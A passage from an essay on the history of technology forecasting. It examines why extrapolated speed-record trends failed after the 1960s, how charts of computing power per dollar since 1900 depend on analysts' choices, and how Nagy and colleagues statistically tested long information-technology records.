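Forecasters turned this kind of extrapolation into a formal method in the 1960s. Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace research group, describes the procedure. The forecaster picks a function, such as moving people quickly, and plots the performance of each technology that has served it. The curves overlap because a new technology usually starts while the old one is still improving. The forecaster then draws the envelope of the curves, which is often a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and extends it.

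The method assumes that development has a kind of inertia, and that a more efficient system takes over before the previous one reaches its limits. In the envelope formula given earlier, the gain from each transition and the time between transitions must stay roughly constant.

Robert Ayres, an American physicist who became a forecaster and economist, was the method's best-known defender. He made his case in a 1968 chapter and a 1969 book, *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, cites both for the argument that past trends are more likely to continue than to break because an economy has so much inertia.

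The argument for using the envelope instead of an engineer's estimate is that the engineer can count only inventions that already exist. In 1935 a good engineer could have shown that a propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips approach the speed of sound, and forecast that aircraft speeds would level off at around 800 km/h. That would have been about right for propeller aircraft but far too low for aircraft in general, because the first jet flew in 1939. Someone extending the envelope would have done better without having heard of jets. Hetman says the method's main advantage is that it avoids the levelling-off built into forecasts for a single technology.

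In the 1960s, many critics attacked technology forecasting in general as technocratic. Mulder's *Technology & the Future*, a course reader from Delft University of Technology, explains that most forecasts of the period treated technology as having its own dynamic, with social effects but no social causes. This turned out to be the most damaging criticism for forecasts of travel speed, because a forecast that leaves out social causes also leaves out customers.

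Hetman had his own doubts about projection. It assumes that the structure behind past trends will persist, which he thought hard to justify wherever society was involved. He expected the envelope itself to become an S-curve in the long run. He also noted that the literature had used the same examples for a decade, and wondered whether the method was making progress. Speed and particle accelerator energy were two of these stock examples. Yet his own chart of speed, whose time axis ends in 2000, continues past chemical rockets to nuclear rockets, interplanetary craft and interstellar craft.

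Another of his charts shows that expecting an S-curve was no protection. It fits US combat aircraft with a logistic curve:

speed = 28,000 / (1 + 140·e^(−0.652x)) km/h

where x is the number of decades since 1920. The ceiling is orbital velocity, which the chart labels a natural limit. It is a sensible one, since anything that goes much faster than that leaves the Earth. The curve gives about 2,500 km/h for 1960, which is close to the fastest fighters of that year. For 2000 it gives 15,900 km/h. The fastest American fighter in service in 2000, the F-15, could reach about 2,650 km/h.

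This forecaster kept within the laws of physics and allowed for saturation, but was still wrong by a factor of six. The early data could not show where speeds would level off, just as early data could not show this for the number of accelerators in the world. The speed of combat aircraft levelled off at less than a tenth of orbital speed.

### Which vehicles count

So far, each forecaster has chosen their own definition of "the speed record". There are at least four reasonable rules for selecting which speeds count, and they give different results.

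The narrowest rule covers only propeller and jet aircraft that take off under their own power. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies aviation records, lists their absolute speed record as 3,530 km/h, set by an American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft in July 1976. A second rule also includes rocket planes, chiefly the X-15, which a bomber carried to altitude and released. An X-15 reached 7,270 km/h in October 1967. The third rule includes any vehicle carrying people, so the record belongs to Apollo 10, which reached 39,900 km/h on its way back from the Moon in May 1969. The fourth removes the requirement for a crew and so includes space probes.

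A forecaster in 1965 could have started each series with the Wright brothers' 48 km/h in 1903, drawn a straight line on logarithmic paper to its 1965 record, and extended the line twenty years.

| Vehicles admitted | Record in 1965 (km/h) | Doubling time, 1903–1965 | Forecast for 1985 (km/h) | Actual record in 1985 (km/h) | Year of that record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller and jet aircraft | 3,330 | 10.1 years | 13,000 | 3,530 | 1976 |
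| The same plus rocket planes | 6,610 | 8.7 years | 32,000 | 7,270 | 1967 |
| Any crewed vehicle | 28,000 | 6.8 years | 220,000 | 39,900 | 1969 |
| Any vehicle | 41,000 | 6.4 years | 360,000 | 250,000 | 1976 |

A rule that admits more successors produces a steeper line. The forecasts from all three crewed series are wrong by factors of about four to six, and the steepest series gives the worst forecast. The series also give different dates for the end of the trend. If only jets count, speed rose until 1976, though by then no rocket plane had beaten the X-15 for nine years. The second rule is hard to state because it is unclear whether the Space Shuttle counts as a rocket plane. The Shuttle had wings, carried a crew and landed on a runway, and in 1981 it came back from orbit at 28,000 km/h. If it counts, the forecast for 1985 was only slightly too high.

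Otherwise, only the last series comes near its forecast, and only because it measures speed differently. Its 250,000 km/h is the speed relative to the Sun of Helios 2, a German-American probe that passed close to the Sun in 1976. The other speeds in the table are relative to the Earth or the air. The Earth moves round the Sun at 107,000 km/h, so the Wright brothers' plane was already moving at more than 100,000 km/h relative to the Sun before it took off. The fastest probes launched by 1985 left the Earth at no more than about 55,000 km/h, less than a sixth of the forecast speed.

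The accelerator chart changed measures in a similar way when physicists switched from beam energy to equivalent energy, but their reason for switching applied equally to the older machines. Measuring speed relative to the Sun would make every earlier point on the speed curve meaningless, so a chart that does this only for probes is close to Goodman's "grue".

Probes have continued to set records, with NASA's Parker Solar Probe reaching about 692,000 km/h in December 2024. Both it and Helios got their speed by falling towards the Sun, so their records depend much more on how close a spacecraft can get without melting than on better engines. Parker's speed is still far below the old trend, which would have reached about 25 million km/h by 2024. A forecaster who had chosen any of the four rules in 1965 and kept to one measure would have been wrong.

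### Why the record stopped rising

Each type of engine ran into its own limit. After propellers, the next difficulty was the speed of sound. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, uses supersonic flight as an example of a hidden chasm in what had looked like a flat plain. Near Mach 1, turbulence grows sharply and the power required climbs much faster than the speed, whereas people had assumed that speed would rise more or less smoothly with engine power. Ayres's choice of example is notable because the envelope method had also assumed a smooth rise.

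Beyond Mach 1 the main problem is heat. A jet engine has to slow the air it takes in, and slowing the air heats it. In the cold air at high altitude, the temperature in kelvins is roughly

217·(1 + 0.2·M²)

where M is the Mach number. At Mach 2, about the speed of the Concorde airliner, that is 118°C, which aluminium can stand. At the SR-71's Mach 3.2 it is nearly 390°C, so its builders used titanium, and its engines were close to the hottest intake air they could tolerate. At the X-15's Mach 6.7 the formula gives around 1,900°C. The X-15 carried its own oxygen and didn't need to take in air, but on its fastest flight the heat burned through part of the structure under its tail.

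Rockets escape the heat by leaving the atmosphere, but then they run into the cost of carrying fuel. Adding a given amount of speed multiplies the launch weight by a fixed factor:

weight ratio = e^(added speed / exhaust speed)

The best chemical rockets have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km per second. Apollo's crews reached about 11 km per second. Doubling the crews' speed would have taken a rocket at least eleven times as heavy as the Saturn V, which already weighed nearly 3,000 tonnes. The next doubling would have multiplied the weight by more than 100. For speed to keep growing exponentially, the weight of chemical rockets would have to grow as the exponential of an exponential. A successor with a much faster exhaust could have changed this. The United States tested one candidate, the nuclear rocket engine, on the ground in the 1960s, but ended the programme in 1973 without flying one.

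Physics made further speed expensive but not impossible, and few people wanted to pay for it. Each doubling of speed saves a passenger half as much time as the one before. A flight of 5,400 km, slightly shorter than London to New York, takes six hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves three hours, doubling it again saves an hour and a half, and a third doubling saves 45 minutes, less than the passenger will spend at the airport. Meanwhile, the cost goes up. Ayres reports that Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as competing subsonic airliners, and that it lost money despite premium fares and large government subsidies.

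The first successful jet airliners, by contrast, were cheaper to run per seat than the propeller aircraft they replaced, partly because a faster plane can make more trips in a day. Airlines bought faster planes to save money, and stopped at about 900 km/h because going faster no longer reduced their costs.

The military had paid for most of the records, then found other ways to meet its needs. Ballistic missiles deliver warheads at nearly orbital speed without a crew, and satellites took over much of the photography that had justified aircraft like the SR-71. In space flight, the American government had wanted to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and once it had, nobody was funding a crewed mission that needed a higher speed. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966 and fell to about 1 percent by 1975.

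The ban on supersonic flight over land and the oil embargo both came in 1973, too late to explain why travel speeds stalled, although a participant in a 1997 forum thread headed *thechnology* argued that air transport would still be on its old curve without them. The X-15 made its last flight in 1968, Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the last crew left the Moon in 1972. The ban did hurt Concorde, but it can't account for military aircraft and spacecraft stalling in the same years.

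Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay about AI forecasts, gives a version closer to the evidence. It says that the last technology in the airspeed series, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second claim needs correcting, because a successor already existed. The X-15 had flown twice as fast, but nobody had a use for it that was worth the price.

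### What a forecaster could have known in 1965

The same essay suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the physical limit, and that a smart economist could have worked out the lack of incentive. The claim about the engineer is fair, because the heating formula was standard in 1965 and the rocket formula dates from 1903. Anyone who combined the rocket formula with a doubling time of seven years would have seen that continuing the trend required a new kind of propulsion almost immediately.

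The economist had a harder job, because government activity suggested that demand for speed was stronger than ever. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde in 1962, the United States had started its own supersonic airliner in 1963, and airlines had reserved delivery positions for both. NASA was still growing, and in May 1965 an American jet set a speed record of 3,330 km/h.

Some less obvious evidence pointed the other way. The cruising speed of new airliners had barely changed since the first Boeing 707s entered service in 1958. The United States had dropped its plan for a fleet of Mach 3 bombers in 1961. In 1964 the government had subjected Oklahoma City to sonic booms several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. An attentive forecaster could have concluded that airlines, generals and voters would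 not keep paying for greater speed indefinitely, but predicting that all three would lose interest within about five years would have been much harder.

A long record does not separate the trends that forecasters could trust from those they could not. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967. About 80 percent of those for computers and communication had come true, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the success in computers and communication to sustained trends that were already visible in 1967. But speed also had a sustained trend by then, and it was longer than the one in computing.

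Albright explains that in computers and communication, falling costs drew in more users and innovators, whose work lowered costs again. It might have helped a forecaster in 1965 to ask whether each gain in speed was making the next one cheaper. This had been true of airliners up to the first jets, but it plainly wasn't afterward. Above Mach 1, each gain raised the price of the next, so the trend depended on sponsors who would pay more each time.

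On this account, most of the fault lies in the assumption about causes. The curve was a reasonable summary of the past, and a forecaster in 1953 who extended it by five years was relying on an arms race that was about to intensify. Stine extended it by twenty years with no particular cause to support it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes the general point that extrapolation works only while the forces behind a trend persist. In the case of speed, those forces had already changed along the way. Merchants, railway companies, airlines and air forces had each paid for part of the rise, but the smooth curve did not show these changes. Physicists' demand for collision energy lasted through every kind of accelerator, whereas demand for speed depended on a new customer every few decades.

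In 2006, Ayres made the kind of check that the speed forecasters had skipped, this time on economic growth. He called the inertia argument the strongest reason to expect exponential growth to continue, then listed seven causes of that growth, among them the division of labour, international trade, saving, the use of cheap natural resources and the rising efficiency with which machines turn fuel into useful work. He thought most of them were nearly exhausted in the industrial countries. Efficiency was the main exception, but most of its large gains dated from before 1970. He applied the inertia argument to this slowdown too, expecting it to continue unless there was a scientific breakthrough or a radical change of policy. He concluded that American growth was almost certainly decelerating and could soon stop altogether.

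The United States did fall into a deep recession in 2008, and its growth since 2006 has been slower than in the decades before. But its output in 2024 was about 40 percent higher than in 2006. Ayres had asked whether the causes of growth would persist. He was right about the slowdown, but he underestimated how long the remaining causes could sustain growth.

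## Computing power per dollar since 1900

Computing kept getting cheaper while the speed record stalled. The best-known chart of this trend is in Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). It plots 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation.

The machines use five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms. In electromechanical calculators, electric motors turn wheels and gears. Relay computers replace the gears with switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Vacuum tubes switch a current without moving parts, transistors do the same inside a solid, and integrated circuits put many transistors on one chip. Moore's Law covers only integrated circuits, so the chart starts long before it. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a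 chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years.

Kurzweil found that the points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Stine's speed curve had bent upward in the same way. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to continue the growth.

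He owed much of this to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) had already charted a century of computing power against cost. To compare an adding machine with a microprocessor, Moravec needed a single measure. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives his formula:

computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

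The measure divides an estimate of the information an average instruction handles, in bits, by the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Someone with a pencil who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them averages 16 seconds per instruction. A machine that cut the addition to 0.7 seconds but didn't speed up multiplication would average 10.6 seconds and score only 1.5 times as high, although it would be ten times faster for a bookkeeper who only added.

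### Graphics chips and AI chips

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept the chart up to date. In steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the seven newest points are all graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. steve.blog's *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) names a custom AI chip from Tesla as the next step. The December 2024 version, in steve.blog's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), runs from GPUs to custom AI chips. Its last point is a prediction for a chip from the company Mythic in 2026.

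That version shows a 10²¹-fold improvement over 128 years, which is 70 doublings, or one every 1.8 years. This total is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's account. If the doubling time was three years until 1950 and two years until 1966, those periods account for 26 doublings. The other 44 would have taken 58 years, or about 16 months each. If computing power per dollar had doubled every year since 1966, as some descriptions of the chart suggest, the newest points would be nearly 20,000 times higher than they are.

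Jurvetson advises businesses to assume that the trend will continue for another 20 years. Over that period, computing power per dollar would grow about 1,900 times at the whole chart's average rate, but a million times if it doubled every year. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* says that Kurzweil's own data for 2023 fell a hundredfold short of his forecast. If that is right, his faster version of the trend has done badly so far.

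Large errors can also be hard to see on a chart this tall. A reader of the 2016 post noticed that Kurzweil's last point, from 2008, had moved to about 2004. Jurvetson found that enlarging the chart for a slide had stretched its parts unevenly, and he replaced the chart. When computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, a four-year shift is an eightfold error.

GPUs and custom AI chips are both integrated circuits, so by Kurzweil's count the chart is still on the fifth technology. In 2016 Jurvetson was investing in molecular electronics and quantum computing as possible successors, but the chart's recent points come from neither. Giving each chip design its own colour makes the trend appear to have survived more transitions than it has.

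The measure has changed too. Jurvetson describes Nvidia's Hopper chips as a transition from GPUs to custom chips, and cites their performance on 8-bit numbers, which are imprecise but good enough for many AI models. Ratings for earlier GPUs usually used 32-bit arithmetic. In 2016 Jurvetson put Nvidia's Titan X, which did 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $1,200, "perfectly on the line". The H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, does about 67 trillion for roughly $30,000, or about a quarter as many per dollar. On 8-bit arithmetic the H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion a second and the Titan X 44 trillion, which makes the H100 almost twice as good per dollar. Comparing the Titan X at 32 bits with the H100 at 8 bits gives a sevenfold improvement per dollar.

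Accelerator physicists could justify changing their measure because collision energy had always mattered. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic is harder to justify, since it is useful for neural networks but too imprecise for much of the scientific work that earlier computers did. Kurzweil's rule of taking the best value for money would also mean choosing a gaming card over the H100. Nvidia's RTX 4090, also from 2022, did about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second for $1,600. That is five to six times as many operations per dollar as the Titan X, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

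### The exchange with Tuomi

In 2002 the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people were stretching Moore's Law far beyond Moore's assumptions. In 2003 he raised similar doubts about the longer trend in a public exchange with Kurzweil about Kurzweil's data.

One disagreement was about the price of the IBM 7090, a transistor computer from 1959. Such prices are easy to dispute. IBM sold a typical 7090 for about $2.9 million or rented it out for about $63,500 a month, so a customer who rented one for seven years paid nearly twice the purchase price. Doubling a machine's price halves its computing power per dollar, which on the chart equals two years of progress at the rate Kurzweil gives for that period.

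The other problem was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the chart places around 1900. Babbage worked on the design from the 1830s until his death in 1871, but nobody ever built the whole machine, so its speed and cost are estimates. Its date is in a sense an estimate too, and dating the machine by its design would move the point about sixty years earlier.

Kurzweil replied that his rule was to plot the most cost-effective machine of each period, and that removing the two disputed points would barely change the trend.

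He was right about the two points. Suppose that 13 of the 49 machines date from before 1950, most of them from after 1938, and that the Analytical Engine is off by a factor of ten from the line through the others. Removing it would change the average growth rate by about 2 percent for the whole century and about 9 percent for the years before 1950. The latter would change a doubling time of 3 years to 2.75 or 3.3 years. The 7090 is near the middle of the chart, where a single point has even less effect on the slope.

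But this checks only for isolated mistakes, and the early data may have errors in common. Nordhaus collected information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Performance estimates for early machines differed by up to a factor of three.

Plotting the most cost-effective machine is a sensible way to define an envelope, but the chart does not quite follow that rule. It includes the Analytical Engine, which nobody could buy, and famous computers that may not have been good value. The rule also needs a definition of cost. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a Japanese abacus champion and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus won four of the five events, and its user added 50 numbers in 75 seconds. Even at $10 each, $1,000 would have bought 100 abacuses, on which 100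 champions could have done 67 additions a second. ENIAC, an electronic computer finished around the same time for about $490,000, did 5,000 a second, or 10 for every $1,000. By hardware price alone, the abacus was the better buy. It stays off the chart only if the wages of the 100 champions are counted, and Nordhaus does include operating costs in his estimates.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curve. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered that the trend became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from 1901 could beat the devices of 2001. The dispute was about the shape of the curve, since nobody doubted that computers had improved. A trend that was flat until 1940 and steep afterwards would also put the devices of 2001 ahead of those of 1901.

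### Seven choices and 128 charts

Anyone who draws such a chart has to make decisions that the data do not settle. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn called these "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. They simulated experiments with no real effect and four ordinary choices, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to collect more data. A researcher free to make all four choices found a "significant" effect 61 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

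The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added that this can happen to an honest researcher who analyses the data only once. The researcher makes reasonable choices after seeing the data, but might have chosen differently if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken compared this to a garden of forking paths. A chart-maker who adds GPUs because ordinary processors have slowed down is in the same position, even if GPUs clearly belong on the chart.

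For computing power per dollar there are at least seven such forks:

| Choice | Options | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Calculations per second, or speed on everyday programs | 62 or 52 percent a year, 1992–2002 |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit or 8-bit arithmetic | About 30 times for the H100 |
| Price deflator | General prices or wages | A gain of 7 trillion or 73 trillion times since 1850 |
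| Unit | Whole machine or processor alone | 45 or 48 percent a year over four decades, in an illustration by Nordhaus |
| Status | Any design or prototype, or only products on sale | Mostly affects machines before 1950 |
| Successors | Central processors only, or GPUs as well | A doubling time of 21 years or under 4, 2015–2022 |
| Start date | 1850 or 1945 | 19 or 45 percent a year |

Seven choices with two options each give 2⁷, or 128, possible series. A chart shows only one of them, though many would look alike and some of the choices overlap.

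In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) had no data on how much of the world's computing GPUs did, so they estimated the cost of computing under several assumptions about that share. If GPUs made up 1 percent of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10 percent a year, the cost of computing fell between 2015 and 2022 at a rate that would halve it every 16 years. If their share grew by 30 percent a year, the halving time was 3.6 years. A version using the mix of chips in the world's top 500 supercomputers gives about 5 years. Whether progress in computing has slowed since 2010 is still in dispute, and these results suggest that the answer depends largely on what one counts.

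The fastest-falling of these indices falls slightly faster than the cost of either central processors or GPUs. It can do so because it reflects both the falling price of each kind of chip and users' move to the kind whose price has fallen further. A composite trend can therefore be steeper than any of its segments during a transition, but the extra slope disappears once everyone has switched.

Still, analysts' choices cannot have created the growth itself. The largest differences in the table are a factor of 30 for precision, about 10 for the deflator and perhaps 4 for counting only the processor in a modern computer. Multiplied together, they come to a factor of roughly a thousand, while the total improvement is in the trillions. But these choices could easily have made growth appear to speed up or slow down over ten or twenty years.

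### Nordhaus's series

The economist William Nordhaus built his series independently of Kurzweil's, from 253 devices. He included ordinary machines as well as the best of each year, and sorted them into seven technologies, starting with calculation by hand. He then estimated a separate growth rate for each period, shown here with the technologies in use:

| Period | Main technologies | Growth a year | Doubling time |
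|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | By hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 61% | 1.1 years |

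These are continuous rates, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

The two accounts disagree most about the early years. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies that computing power per dollar grew about 10,000-fold between 1910 and 1950. Nordhaus's rates imply that it grew about 12-fold, with nearly all of the growth after 1945. The early data are poor, but even the highest growth rate in the statistical range for Nordhaus's first period, about 2.6 percent a year, gives a doubling time of 27 years.

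Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, though the data are also consistent with neighbouring years. Electronic computers were replacing mechanical calculators at the time, so the biggest changes in mechanism and rate in the series came together. A forecaster in 1935 who extended the trend would have underestimated computing power per dollar by a factor of more than a million within fifty years, an error in the opposite direction from Stine's.

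Nordhaus's break falls in the middle of World War II, when governments were paying for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. This timing counts against the claim in an earlier post on steve.blog that the pace of innovation is independent of the economy because neither the Great Depression nor the world wars changed the long-term trend. The series also has so few reliable points before 1940 that it could hardly show an effect of the Depression.

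The evidence for a composite trend is better after 1945. Growth stayed at around 40 percent a year as transistors replaced tubes, then slowed for a decade or more, for reasons Nordhaus could not identify. The rate varied much more within the microprocessor era, from 22 percent to 74 percent, than it did between the tube and transistor eras. The table shows a jump, a gradual slowdown and then a surge, rather than Kurzweil's smooth acceleration.

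Other series show a similar broad trend since the war. The research group AI Impacts cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled every 1.7 years. It also notes that the vertical axis of a chart in an earlier paper by Nordhaus seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. That would not affect his growth rates, because multiplying every value by the same factor does not change how fast the values grow.

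In all the series compared, computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years on average since about 1945, and it kept growing quickly when transistors replaced tubes and when chips replaced separate transistors. Whether growth accelerated steadily and whether the trend was continuous from 1900 both depend on which series is used. How strongly the few transitions after 1945 support a forecast is a statistical question, but Nordhaus points out, as a reason for caution, that all the progress in the last three decades of his series came from improving one technology, the microprocessor, within a computer design that dates from 1946.

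### What could keep the trend going

Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, suggests several causes that might keep the trend going from one technology to the next. A forecaster needs a cause that acted on every segment. If the forecast includes a rate, that cause must also have its own pace.

His main explanation is that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used computers to design chips that automated factories made. This explains the progress in integrated circuits well and in transistor computers to some extent. It hardly explains the progress in earlier machines, since nobody needed a calculator's computing power to design a better calculator.

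Whether better tools produce a steady rate depends on how much they help. Suppose progress depends on the computing power P already available:

dP/dt = k·P^a

The growth rate is then k·P^(a−1), which is constant only if a is exactly 1. By Nordhaus's estimates, computing power per dollar rose about three trillion times between 1945 and 2006. If a had been 1.1, the growth rate would have risen nearly 18 times, and if a had been 0.9, it would have fallen by the same factor. The actual rate stayed between 22 and 74 percent. Either a was very close to 1 or something else, such as the growing difficulty of making better chips, cancelled out most of the benefit of better tools. Kurzweil's cause explains why improvement continues but does not determine its rate.

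He adds that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. The early calculator industry is a counterexample. According to Nordhaus, manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. That growth must have brought in a great deal of money, yet the machines improved slowly until electronics arrived. Money may matter more when a technology still has a lot of room for improvement, as the microprocessor did.

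Another cause Kurzweil gives is that innovators try to improve products by a multiple, such as two, rather than by a fixed amount. This could apply to every segment, though he gives no evidence that makers of mechanical calculators thought this way. If this is true, it explains why growth is exponential when new products appear at regular intervals, but it doesn't explain the intervals. In the envelope formula, the growth rate is ln(r)/T, where r is the size of each step and T is the time between steps. Aiming for multiples would at most fix r, so performance could double every two years or every twenty.

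Industry roadmaps can also set the intervals. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes an IBM research manager, Randy Isaac, who thought Moore's Law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals". From the early 1990s, American chipmakers published joint roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need and when, and companies in other countries later joined them. A firm that makes lithography machines has to know years ahead what its customers will want, so a shared timetable helps suppliers and chipmakers to be ready at the same time. Of all the proposed causes, roadmaps come closest to predicting a steady rate, but they also cover the least, because they apply to only part of the integrated-circuit segment. The chipmakers based their timetable on past progress, so the roadmaps can help to explain why a trend continued but not how it began, and they contain no timetable for a technology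 that replaces chips.

The last cause is meant to produce the successors. Kurzweil argues that as a technology nears its limits, pressure builds and money flows into alternatives. His example is the vacuum tube, which engineers could no longer shrink around 1960 while keeping a vacuum inside. By then transistors had a strong market in portable radios. This account also fits the move from separate transistors to integrated circuits, because wiring thousands of transistors together by hand was becoming impractical. It fits the move from mechanical to electronic computing much less well, because the new machines came out of wartime projects that needed far more speed than any calculator offered.

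Even in Kurzweil's example, most of the pressure for new technology came from outside computing. Engineers had developed the vacuum tube for radio and telephone networks, and Bell Labs developed the transistor largely to replace tubes and mechanical switches in the telephone system. Coyle and Hampton note that GPUs began as graphics chips. Computer designers often found the next technology already on sale in another industry. Pressure to find a replacement explains why they adopted it quickly, but when it became available depended on radios, telephones and video games.

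In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil uses the same cause to explain why transport has not had a new paradigm. He says people feel little pressure for one because communication technology now meets much of the need to travel. But airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, so demand for travel grew greatly while planes got no faster. Passengers wanted cheaper tickets much more than speed. Whether strong demand reliably produces a successor is still disputed. Pressure is also of little use to a forecaster who can measure it only by seeing whether a successor came.

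## Storage, bandwidth and computation: statistical tests of long records

Jurvetson writes on steve.blog that general capabilities such as computing power, storage and bandwidth tend to follow "a pure exponential" across many technologies. In 2011, researchers led by Béla Nagy of the Santa Fe Institute tested this idea on six long series and rejected it for all of them because the doubling times had been getting shorter.

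### Six series of records

Nagy's group used data from Koh and Magee, two researchers at MIT who sort technologies by function instead of by mechanism (*A functional approach for studying technological progress*, 2008). Their grid combines three things a technology can act on (matter, energy and information) with five things it can do to them (transform, transport, store, exchange and control). For example, a truck transports matter and a battery stores energy. They measure how well a device performs its function for a given amount of a scarce input, such as space or money.

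In an earlier paper, from 2006, they had done this for three information functions, with two measures for each:

| Function | Measures | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Data per unit of volume; data per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transport | Data per second; data per second, allowing for distance and cost | Single cables, coaxial cables, optical cables |
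| Computation | Instructions per second; instructions per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic scale and found growth of 19 to 37 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every two to four years. They saw no jumps when one technology replaced another. Energy technologies, which they studied next, also improved without jumps, but only by 3 to 13 percent a year.

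They argue that energy technologies improve more slowly because they lose energy at every step and run into limits on efficiency, while information technologies divide more easily into parts that engineers can improve separately. This is one of the few proposed causes that bear on the rate of a composite trend, but it predicts only which field will improve faster, not by how much.

The grid is a better selection rule than a list of famous computers because it selects devices by how well they perform a function, whatever their mechanism. But these two papers cover only six of the fifteen cells. The speed of travel falls under the transport of matter, one of the cells they don't cover, so their sample omits the best-known plateau in a composite trend.

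*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) follows Koh and Magee in keeping a data point only if no earlier device had matched it. This rule is practical because figures for most old machines are missing, and a historian needs to find only the best ones. But under it a series can never fall, and a stall adds no data points. A series for the speed of crewed vehicles, for example, would end with Apollo 10 in 1969, and a curve fitted to it today would show a steep rise and no plateau. An analyst therefore has to take into account how long ago the last record was set.

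### Four curves

The usual way to fit an exponential is a linear regression on the logarithm of performance:

log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

Here y is performance, β is the growth rate and ε is each point's distance from the line. Ordinary regression assumes that these distances are independent of one another. In a series of records they can't be, because a machine far ahead of its time raises the bar for the next record, which will then probably be above the line too. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the distances be correlated:

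Cov(ε(t), ε(t′)) = σ²·e^(−|t − t′|/ρ)

where σ² is their variance and ρ is the time over which the correlation fades. If ρ is ten years, two machines built two years apart have a correlation of 0.82, and two built thirty years apart have a correlation of 0.05. Allowing for this guards against mistaking one long run of good machines for a change in the trend.

They compared four curves. The first was the plain exponential. The second was a two-piece exponential, with one growth rate before some date and another after it, and the data determined the date. The third was a double exponential, Kurzweil's proposal, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The fourth was a power function:

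y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the plain exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.693 times the size of λ, until it reaches zero and the curve reaches infinity. Stine's speed curve has the same form with λ at about −0.16, so its doubling time shrank by roughly 40 days a year.

In all six series, λ was significantly negative, which rules out the plain exponential. The two-piece curve also fitted significantly better than the plain exponential in all six. This second result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test treats the date of the break as an ordinary parameter. The date has no meaning if there was no break, and searching through many dates makes it more likely that an apparent break will turn up by chance.

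*Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014) helps explain why a rejection like this can be consistent with Kurzweil's claims of exponential growth. Kurzweil uses "exponential" loosely, for any very fast growth, whereas Tuomi used it strictly in their exchange about computing. Nagy's group rejected exponential growth in the strict sense, which requires a constant doubling time.

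To rank the other curves, they used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a curve for each extra parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters)·ln(number of points) − 2·ln(likelihood)

Lower scores are better. The two-piece curve has two more parameters than the plain exponential, so with 20 points it scores better only if it makes the data more than 20 times as likely as the plain exponential does. The two-piece curve scored better than the power function in five of the six series, all except data per second. The double exponential scored worse than the power function in four of the six. But the differences were too small for Nagy and colleagues to rank these three curves.

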